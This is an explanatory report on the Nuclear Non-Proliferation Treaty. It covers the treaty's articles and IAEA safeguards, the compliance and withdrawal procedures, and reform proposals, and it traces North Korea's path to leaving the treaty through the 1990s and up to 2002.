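# Withdrawals from and violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by North Korea, the United States and Russia, and what they show about the treaty's durability

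## What does the treaty require, and who has left or broken it?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It has 191 members, according to *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United Nations' press account of the members' latest five-yearly meeting.

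North Korea is the only member that has ever announced its withdrawal from the NPT, with effect from January 2003. The United States and Russia are still members, though other governments accuse them of breaking the treaty, and both have left or broken other nuclear agreements. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. All three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own.

Leaving the NPT, breaching it and leaving some other nuclear agreement are separate acts. A member may lawfully leave on three months' notice. A member that breaches the treaty is still bound by it, as Iran is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' nuclear material, has twice found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iranian lawmakers have registered bills to leave the treaty, and the head of parliament's national security committee says parliament is ready to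 pass them quickly if the country's leadership makes that decision, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* ("Iran's parliament is ready to leave the NPT 'in the shortest time'").

A state can also withdraw from another agreement without leaving or violating the NPT. In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but its NPT duties did not change. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. The expiry bears on their duty to negotiate disarmament, but it was not a withdrawal from the NPT.

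### The bargain, article by article

The treaty text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. It centres on an exchange between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it builds nuclear weapons later. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

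Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, manufacture or "otherwise acquire" such weapons, or seek help in making them. Where manufacture begins is disputed. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1968, William Foster, the American arms control director, thought a complete definition was impossible but gave two examples that would count: building a prototype, and producing parts whose only use is in a bomb. In 2005 the US State Department went further and judged Iran in violation of Article II based on the whole pattern of its activities and their apparent purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that not all experts accept that reading.

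Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that check whether the material is going to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members undertake to share equipment and knowledge. The treaty does not limit how far a member may enrich uranium or ban it from separating plutonium, so a member can lawfully build much of what a weapons programme would need, provided it does so under inspection and for peaceful ends.

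Article VI also commits every member, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets, and members have long argued about what it requires.

### Bomb material, and how much of it matters

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or above as highly enriched, and weapon-grade uranium is around 90 per cent. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a state must separate it chemically from the spent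 fuel, a step called reprocessing.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, allowing for losses in processing, and not the minimum a bomb needs, as people often assume. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's figure determines how often it inspects, because visits must be frequent enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between them. Halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the visits, and the agency is chronically short of money.

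Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. It depends on the size of the stock, its enrichment and the number of working centrifuges. Enrichment matters a lot because enriching uranium to 60 per cent already removes nearly all the unwanted material. Ignoring losses, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 3,500 kg of natural uranium, 680 kg enriched to 3.67 per cent (the limit in the 2015 Iran deal), 42 kg at 60 per cent or 28 kg at 90 per cent.

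Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That is about ten significant quantities, though the uranium would still have to be enriched further and built into working weapons. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could not give the size or location of the stockpile, or the number of centrifuges, so outsiders cannot now calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence.

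### What inspectors do

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct and complete, and completeness is harder to check. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, monitor it with cameras and seals, take environmental samples, and study satellite images and intelligence from governments. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes the next steps in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A mismatch involving a significant quantity of nuclear material, or a refusal of access, becomes a possible "anomaly" and goes to the Director General, the agency's head. The state first gets a chance to explain.

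Inspectors mostly see what a state has declared, unless it has accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement from the 1990s that gives them wider access. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but according to Heinonen, only one has succeeded, in Romania, which had requested it. The agency also has less authority where there is no nuclear material, so it may be largely unable to investigate computer studies of a warhead.

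The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept these safeguards. They have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspection of particular items and plants.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

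The treaty has no court, no penalties of its own, and no procedure for deciding that a member has broken it. The IAEA is not an NPT body and can judge only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. Governments decide what happens after that, in four steps.

1. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who reports it to the Board of Governors. The IAEA's statute makes this sound automatic ("shall report"), but in 2003 the agency's lawyers advised Director General Mohamed ElBaradei that the timing and the wording were discretionary. Washington wanted the word "non-compliance" about Iran, in order to trigger a referral. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Tehran and did not. ElBaradei wrote "breaches".
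2. The Board, made up of 35 governments, decides whether the breach amounts to non-compliance and calls on the state to put it right. Members have never agreed on a definition of the term.
3. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Here too the statute has "shall", while the standard safeguards agreement has "may". On its own authority the Board can do little more than cut off technical aid, ask for the return of equipment and suspend a state's membership rights.
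4. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the permanent five are the same states as the NPT's nuclear-weapon states.

Trevor Findlay, a scholar of arms control verification, writes in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016) that real cases seldom follow this path. Governors dislike reporting a fellow member, prefer to ask for more verification, and may want to keep a case away from a Council where a veto could block it. Findlay also found that support for non-compliance findings shrank from one vote to the next. Four years later, Heinonen still described the majorities as overwhelming.

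The latest vote fits Findlay's view better. Inspectors reported on 1 September 2026 that Iran was refusing to engage with them, and on 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to send the case to the Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rated Council action unlikely. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that, eight days after the Board's vote, the two countries vetoed a draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. That draft was not about the Board's referral, but a resolution on the referral would face the same two vetoes. The Council has acted on referrals when its permanent members agreed. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council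 passed six resolutions in four years, four of them with sanctions or other restrictions. It passed none in response when the Board reported Syria in 2011.

### Who has done what

The table lists the eight safeguards cases that reached the Board, in order of the first finding or Board discussion, and then the accusations against the United States and Russia. The treaty article given for each safeguards case is an inference, because the IAEA does not rule on the NPT. Hiding nuclear material from inspectors suggests a breach of Article III, and apparent work towards a weapon suggests a breach of Article II. Heinonen judged that North Korea and four of the five Middle Eastern states, evidently all but Egypt, appeared to have been working towards a weapon.

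| State | Alleged act | Article | Who made a finding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret weapons programme with undeclared material | III, II | IAEA Board | July 1991 |
| Romania | Undeclared small-scale reprocessing in 1985 | III | Director General; the Board's chair took note, without a resolution | June 1992 |
| North Korea | Plutonium work at odds with its declaration; refusal of a special inspection | III, II | IAEA Board | April 1993 |
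| Libya | Undeclared enrichment programme | III, II | IAEA Board | March 2004 |
| South Korea | Undeclared laboratory enrichment and plutonium separation | III | No formal finding; Board voiced "serious concern" | November 2004 |
| Egypt | Repeated failure to report material and facilities | III | No formal finding; Board voiced concern | February 2005 |
| Iran | Undeclared nuclear activities over many years | III, II | IAEA Board | September 2005 |
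| Iran | Failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | III | IAEA Board | June 2025 |
| Syria | Undeclared reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007 | III, II | IAEA Board | June 2011 |
| United States | Keeping its arsenal; stationing nuclear weapons with allies | VI, I | Nobody | None |
| Russia | Keeping its arsenal; stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus; nuclear threats and seizure of a Ukrainian nuclear plant | VI, I; none named for the last two | Nobody | None |

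The Arms Control Association dates the second finding against Iran to June 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which goes through the resolutions one by one, dates it to 12 June 2025 and identifies no new formal finding in the June 2026 resolution.

Romania's case is the mildest. In May 1992 its new government told the IAEA that scientists under the previous regime had secretly carried out laboratory reprocessing, and invited inspectors in. The Board reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes" only, and no further action followed. South Korea also confessed to secret experiments, including the enrichment of milligrams of uranium in 2000, and the Board did not inform the Council at all. Heinonen concedes that such choices could raise questions about consistency. Still, leniency can encourage states to report their own violations, and the system depends heavily on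 their doing so. Three of the eight reported themselves, and routine inspection exposed only North Korea and Egypt.

The blank entries for the United States and Russia do not prove compliance, because no inspectorate checks Article VI and both countries hold a veto in the Security Council, which would hear a complaint. Kimball argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament duty. At the May 2026 review conference, Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to give up their arsenals a "manifest violation". The European Union's delegate accused Moscow of undermining all three pillars of the treaty (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use) through its nuclear threats and its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia power plant.

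The Congressional Research Service suggests that a review conference could declare a member in violation. But the conference adopts its documents by consensus, so an accused member taking part could block the declaration. In 2026, negotiators cut the draft's passages on Iran's non-compliance to one disputed paragraph and removed every mention of North Korea. They still failed to agree, for the third conference in a row.

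## How does a state withdraw, and can anyone stop it?

Article X.1, the withdrawal clause, gives each member the right to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to all the other members and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of those events.

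The treaty defines none of these terms. On an ordinary reading, the events must be unusual and related to nuclear weapons, so a trade quarrel would not qualify. But the words "if it decides" in the first sentence leave that judgment to the departing state, and the third sentence requires it to state only the events it "regards as" a danger to its interests. The clause does not require anyone to accept the notice.

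### Where the wording came from

The drafters took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the American and Soviet sides, tell the clause's history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The first British and American draft of the test ban listed specific grounds for leaving, such as another party's breach, or tests by an outsider that might endanger the departing state. It also let that state request a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. Washington had in mind senators who might want the right to resume testing if China began. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, held that any state could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and objected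 to any wording that hinted at China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" because it was vague.

Soviet negotiators doubted that the NPT needed a withdrawal clause. They argued that states always have a sovereign right to leave, and feared that spelling it out might suggest otherwise, according to Nielsen and Simpson's *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (2004). The Americans insisted on one, again citing the Senate. Italy and West Germany also wanted a way out, because they were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely while others kept theirs, and worried about what would happen if NATO dissolved. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify leaving. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, still interprets the clause as letting each party judge whether events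 justify withdrawal, and concludes that the NPT does not bind Germany permanently.

In 1967 the American and Soviet drafters added to the 1963 wording a requirement that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council as well as the other parties, and that its notice include a statement of reasons. Several governments proposed changes, none of which the drafters accepted. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only over breaches of the treaty or the supply of nuclear weapons by an outside state. Burma wanted failure to disarm to count as grounds for withdrawal, and Nigeria wanted to add a neighbour's refusal to join. Romania proposed deleting the statement of reasons. Brazil wanted to let a state leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its interests.

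Brazil also objected to the Council's role. Its delegate said in February 1968 that the UN Charter had charged the Council with keeping the peace, "not with participating in the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty", and that some Council members might not belong to the NPT. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate gave a fuller answer in March. He said the other parties should hear the reasons for withdrawal from the departing state itself, and that having them first-hand would help the Council do its work.

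### Who judges the reasons?

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Frederic Kirgis, an American professor of international law, argued two weeks after North Korea's announcement that it does not matter whether a state's reasons are objectively true, because each party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger (*North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, 2003). Customary law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty has no procedure for testing that. Joyner (2012) agrees in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* and goes further, arguing that other governments and the Council may criticise a state's reasons but cannot overrule them.

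Joyner also cites state practice, noting that no state challenged the validity of the United States' reasons when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a nearly identical clause. Bunn and Timerbaev reject the comparison because that treaty had two parties and did not require notice to the UN Security Council.

Bunn and the arms control lawyer John Rhinelander argue the opposing case in *NPT Withdrawal*. They reason that the drafters of 1967 brought in the Council on purpose and so must have meant it to act. In their view, if the Council finds that an exit might threaten the peace, it can delay the exit, attach conditions to it or forbid it, and can authorise force. They read Article X as advance consent to all this by every party, including the state that leaves.

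The text gives little support to that last step. It requires a state to notify the Council, not to ask its permission, and the two phrases that leave the judgement to the departing state are hard to explain away. The 1968 exchange does not help much either. Bunn and Rhinelander say the Soviet delegate agreed with Brazil that the additions limited the right to leave. But the part of the reply that Bunn quotes in the article with Timerbaev is about who should supply the reasons and why the Council would find them useful. It does not mention the Council approving a withdrawal. Nielsen and Simpson, drawing on the fullest study of the negotiations, conclude that the Council may review and judge the grounds for withdrawal but may not veto it.

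Even so, Bunn and Rhinelander are right that the Security Council can act when a state withdraws. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it impose binding measures against a threat to the peace, and it would have that power even if Article X did not mention the Council. Kirgis, on the other side of the argument, agrees. A lawful withdrawal could still be part of a threat to the peace, and the Council could respond with sanctions. It can also impose duties that the NPT does not contain, as it did in 2006 when it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the treaty permits. So the Council could order a departing state to let inspectors stay and stop running its reprocessing plant, which matters more in practice than whether the state is formally still a member. But a permanent member can veto any such measure, and according to Bunn and Rhinelander, China blocked action over North Korea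 in both 1993 and 2003.

American governments have moved between the two readings. In 1968 the United States wanted the Security Council to discuss withdrawals. At the 2005 review conference its delegate, Sally Horn, called withdrawal "a sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev thought inconsistent with the American position in the negotiations. In a 2007 working paper quoted by Joyner, the United States conceded that the NPT gives no power to stop a withdrawal, even when the reasons are "frivolous or improper".

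Even if nobody can reject a government's reasons for withdrawing, having to state them might embarrass it out of leaving on a pretext. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter written in 2004 for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Ahlström found no such effect in the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 or North Korea's from the NPT in 2003. Neither state gave persuasive reasons, and neither had suffered for it by the time Ahlström wrote. The finding rests on only these two cases because there were no others to study.

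### What ends on exit, and what does not

On the day a withdrawal takes effect, the state's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons ends, and so does its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Kirgis quotes Article 26 of North Korea's agreement, which keeps it in force only while the country "is party to the Treaty". Inspectors lose their legal right to inspect just when their reports would matter most. An older type of agreement, covering particular plants or materials, does not depend on NPT membership, but most members don't have one.

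A state that withdraws is still responsible for what it did as a member. Article 70 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, releases the state from further performance but preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose before it left. A state that secretly separated plutonium one year and withdrew the next is therefore still responsible for having done so. Withdrawal also does not end promises of peaceful use that the state made to a supplier in a separate contract, or the Security Council's orders, because those rest on the UN Charter.

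Kirgis thinks a defective notice probably does not cancel a state's withdrawal. He argues that the three months' notice is a promise rather than a condition, so a state that skips it breaks a duty and might in theory owe compensation, but is still out. Joyner agrees, following the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who compares the rule with the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report, and nobody thinks their acts stop being self-defence as a result. Not all governments have taken this view of withdrawal. The Council's 2009 resolution on North Korea, in the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, demanded that the country retract its announcement of withdrawal and "return" to the NPT. The first demand implies that the announcement could still be undone, while the second suggests that the country had already left. As of May 2026,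 the other NPT members did not recognise the withdrawal as valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

The treaty has no provision on the reactors, centrifuges and know-how that a state acquired as a member. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Pursues Penalty for Renouncing NPT*, Thomas Countryman, an American assistant secretary of state, described in 2013 how a country can join, accept help for peaceful purposes, then leave and use the technology for weapons. Most reform proposals have tried to close this gap.

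### Twenty years of proposals

The first two proposals came in 2004, at a meeting to prepare for the 2005 review conference, and Bunn and Rhinelander summarise both. Germany's *Strengthening the NPT against withdrawal and non-compliance* proposed that a state in breach of the treaty should not be able to use the right to withdraw. Everything nuclear that a state had obtained as a party to the treaty would stay under safeguards for ever. France's *Strengthening the nuclear non-proliferation regime* kept the right to withdraw and dealt with the consequences of using it. A departing state would remain responsible for its earlier violations, the Council could forbid it to use what it had imported, and the goods would go back to the supplier.

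Neither plan would have done much about North Korea. Its plutonium came from a reactor that its engineers copied from a published British design, and the fuel was probably uranium from its own mines.

By May 2005 the European Union had combined the two approaches, though it dropped the German idea of barring violators from leaving. *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed that the three-month notice period start only when every government and the Council had received written notice, and that no earlier declaration could shorten it. That was plainly a response to North Korea, which had given one day's notice by counting days from 1993. The Council would urgently consider the case, including whether to call for a special inspection. Under the proposal, preparing to leave in order to build weapons would violate the treaty's objectives. The United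 States also wanted consequences for a state that left, but accepted its right to leave. Horn's statement, in Scoop's *NPT Article X*, stressed that a state remains accountable for violations it has not remedied. These proposals lapsed because the 2005 conference agreed on nothing of substance.

The Security Council went further than any review conference has. In September 2009, at a summit chaired by Barack Obama, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, undertaking to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirming that a state remains responsible for earlier violations. The resolution is weaker on equipment. It "encourages" suppliers to reserve a right to take back what they have sold, and "urges" them to require safeguards that would continue after a customer's own safeguards agreement ended. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges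 Support for Progress* (2009). In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* (2022), Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, calls the resolution non-binding and the only action that has come of all these proposals.

Later proposals were more modest. The NPT Review Conference's *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) is a working paper from 39 states, including all five nuclear-weapon states. It repeats the European rule on when the notice period starts, and recommends an urgent meeting of the IAEA's Board to establish a final inventory of the departing state's safeguarded items. It says only that suppliers "could" arrange for the return of equipment, and that it does not seek to amend the treaty. That year's conference also ended without a final document. In 2020 Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards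 department when North Korea left, asked the Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance, defining any notice of withdrawal as a threat to the peace. The Council has not done so. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) still listed "discouraging withdrawal".

Procedure is part of the reason none of this has changed the treaty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's Board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. A government thinking of leaving could decline to ratify. Review conferences can interpret the treaty, but only by consensus. The president of the 2026 conference, quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), called a single paragraph about Iran a "very important reason" for its failure.

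Many governments also do not want withdrawal to become harder. Ford names Iran, which has an obvious interest in being able to leave, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. Its members already regard the treaty as unequal and resist being bound to it more tightly while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. Ford blames Russia and China for the Security Council's paralysis on the subject, arguing that they tolerate proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States. Their conduct in the Council over North Korea fits that argument, but it does not explain why both put their names to the 2015 paper. They may have found it easy to support recommendations that bound nobody.

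Ford wants withdrawal to have serious consequences, but he defends the right to withdraw. He thinks changing the terms after states have ratified the treaty would be unfair, and that a democracy that had lost its allies and faced invasion might have a good reason to leave. Italy and West Germany worried about a similar situation in the 1960s.

### Ninety days against a few weeks

The notice period is supposed to give other governments time to respond. Bunn and Timerbaev expected them to use it to consult, gather information and negotiate a Council resolution. Whether three months is enough depends on how close the state already is to a bomb.

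The standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium is the separative work unit (SWU). Uranium has a value per kilogram of V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The work needed is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the starting material. Making 28 kg of 90 per cent uranium, which contains one significant quantity, takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Starting from 60 per cent uranium, with waste at 20 per cent, takes about 60 SWU.

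Suppose a state has 170 centrifuges that each do 5 SWU a year. They would need more than six years to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium, but less than four weeks from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. To finish within the notice period, the state would need roughly 4,400 such machines if it started with natural uranium, or about 50 if it started at 60 per cent. These rough figures ignore losses and the time needed to connect the machines, and the state would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device.

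Three months' notice is a real warning if a state starts with natural uranium and a small plant, but a state with a stock at 60 per cent could finish the enrichment two months before the notice expires. Because the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, a member can also lawfully build up its stock before giving notice. Other governments would then learn little from the notice that they had not already learned from the inspectors' reports.

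During the three-month notice period, the state remains a member of the treaty, its safeguards agreement stays in force, and moving material out of the inspectors' sight is still a breach. These duties help only if inspectors can locate and reach the material, which they currently cannot do in Iran. The notice period also leaves time for a deal if the government is using its notice to bargain. In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States.

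## How and why did North Korea leave?

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 because it wanted power reactors from the Soviet Union. Moscow apparently would supply them only to treaty members, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. North Korea already had a small Soviet research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and its engineers had built a second reactor there that used local natural uranium and had an electrical output of 5 megawatts.

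North Korea's own account matches this. In January 2003, the state news agency KCNA (2003) said that Western suppliers had turned the country down and that the Soviet Union had then made treaty membership a condition for supplying reactors. The deal that followed, for three large reactors, got no further than a land survey, so North Korea had taken on the treaty's duties without receiving the reactors it had joined to get.

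Membership in the treaty obliged North Korea to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 18 months, but it took more than six years. KCNA, the state news agency, blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea and on Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad, and in January 1992 the two allies called off Team Spirit. North Korea signed the agreement that month, and it took effect on 10 April 1992. Until then inspectors had no right to examine the 5-megawatt reactor, which had been running since the mid-1980s.

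### What the samples showed

North Korea declared its nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It said it had reprocessed spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste at the reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up alongside plutonium-239, so the ratio of the two indicates how long the fuel was in use. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 indicates when the plutonium was reprocessed. That ratio is e^(λt) − 1 at t years after reprocessing, where λ is about 0.048 per year. It is roughly 0.05 after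 one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. Plutonium from a single reprocessing campaign should all give the same date, and its waste should have the same isotopic make-up.

By July 1992 the IAEA had found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste that supposedly came from the same batch. The agency's analyses pointed to several reprocessing campaigns, which meant that North Korea might have undeclared plutonium. The agency put the possible amount at "grams or kilograms". A few grams would be laboratory work, while 8 kg is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Samples could show that more plutonium had been separated, but not how much.

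North Korea gave its rebuttal in a paper to the 1995 review conference (United Nations, 1995). It said that one mismatch came from an error in the agency's calculations, and that the other arose because solution from a basic extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank. With the second explanation, North Korea seems to admit some plutonium work beyond the declared campaign.

The waste could have settled the matter, and the agency believed two sites at Yongbyon were connected with it. In September 1992 its officials visited one, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. The agency later received information indicating another level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the site was military and that the agency was using intelligence from a third party. The agency replied that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection,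 and later offered to discuss how to protect non-nuclear secrets.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, formally demanded access to both places under its power of special inspection. North Korea refused. On 25 February the Board backed Blix without a vote and set a one-month deadline.

### The first notice

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev summarize its reasons as that spring's Team Spirit exercise, which the allies had resumed, and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity. Blix answered the same day that the safeguards agreement would bind the country for another three months. North Korea still turned the inspectors away, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

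The United States, Russia and Britain are the treaty's depositaries, the governments that hold its official papers. In a 1993 statement in UN records, they questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty, and recalled that they had given North Korea security assurances as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In May, the UN Security Council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider, but it carried no penalty, and China abstained. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, China blocked stronger action.

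Direct talks with the United States halted the withdrawal after the Council had failed to do so. In a joint statement on 11 June 1993, with one day of the notice period left, the United States gave assurances against the use or threat of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary.

Article X has no provision for suspending a notice, and North Korea used the gap to claim a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. It set out the claim in a memorandum held by the United Nations (1994). It held that it owed the agency only enough access to keep the monitoring going, which in 1993 meant letting inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their equipment. KCNA quoted both Blix and an American official as accepting the idea. ElBaradei, Blix's successor, called the status "legally untenable" and told the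 Board that the Board and the agency's General Conference had both rejected it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003).

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor without inspectors present, although the IAEA had repeatedly asked to be there. The rods were evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. On 13 June, after the IAEA's Board had cut off technical help, North Korea left the agency. Kirgis points out that this ended neither its NPT membership nor its safeguards agreement. Some accounts misdate the first notice of withdrawal from the NPT, perhaps through confusion with this step. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) twice refers to a withdrawal suspended in 1994, though elsewhere it gives the right year. The documents date the notice to 12 March 1993 and its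 suspension to 11 June 1993.

### The Agreed Framework, 1994–2002

The United States seriously considered military action over the unloaded fuel. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter helped calm the crisis, and on 21 October 1994 the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework. Under its main terms, North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants, and in return an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, the type commonly used in nuclear power stations.

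| Who promised | What | Record by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | To freeze its own reactors and reprocessing plant, with the IAEA watching, and eventually dismantle them | Kept the freeze for eight years; dismantling was not yet due |
| North Korea | To stay in the NPT and accept full inspection once much of the new reactor project was in place | Stayed in; the IAEA never verified the 1992 declaration |
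| North Korea | To carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which ruled out uranium enrichment | Washington accused it of enriching in secret |
| United States | To provide two reactors, with 2003 as the target date | Prepared the site; poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| United States | To supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Supplied oil, irregularly by North Korea's account, until late 2002 |
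| United States | To normalise relations and reduce trade barriers | Eased some sanctions early on and announced more relief in September 1999 |
| United States | To give formal assurances against nuclear attack or threats | Named North Korea as a possible nuclear target in a 2001 policy review |

The freeze was valuable to the United States because a larger reactor that North Korea had expected to finish in 1995 could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

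North Korea's main complaint was delay. According to KCNA, the consortium signed the supply contract almost eight months late, broke ground only in August 1997, and had done no more than basic site work by 2003. The International Peace Institute credits the project with substantial progress on infrastructure, but nobody claims that the reactors were close to completion.

North Korea did not have to allow full inspections until the turbines and generators arrived, so each year of construction delay also postponed inspectors' examination of the plutonium at issue in 1992. KCNA claimed that if the work had stayed on schedule, the equipment would have arrived around 2000 and full inspections would have followed. By the same account, the United States said in August 2002 that it could no longer support the project unless inspections started at once. The two governments were therefore already arguing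 over who should move next when the uranium dispute began.

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. Enrichment offered a way to make a bomb without using the frozen plants. KCNA's account puts an American envoy's visit in October 2001, but apparently means this one. The North Koreans seemed at first to confirm the charge and later denied it. By about 2009 their government said it was developing such a programme, but that does not establish how far the work had gone in 2002.

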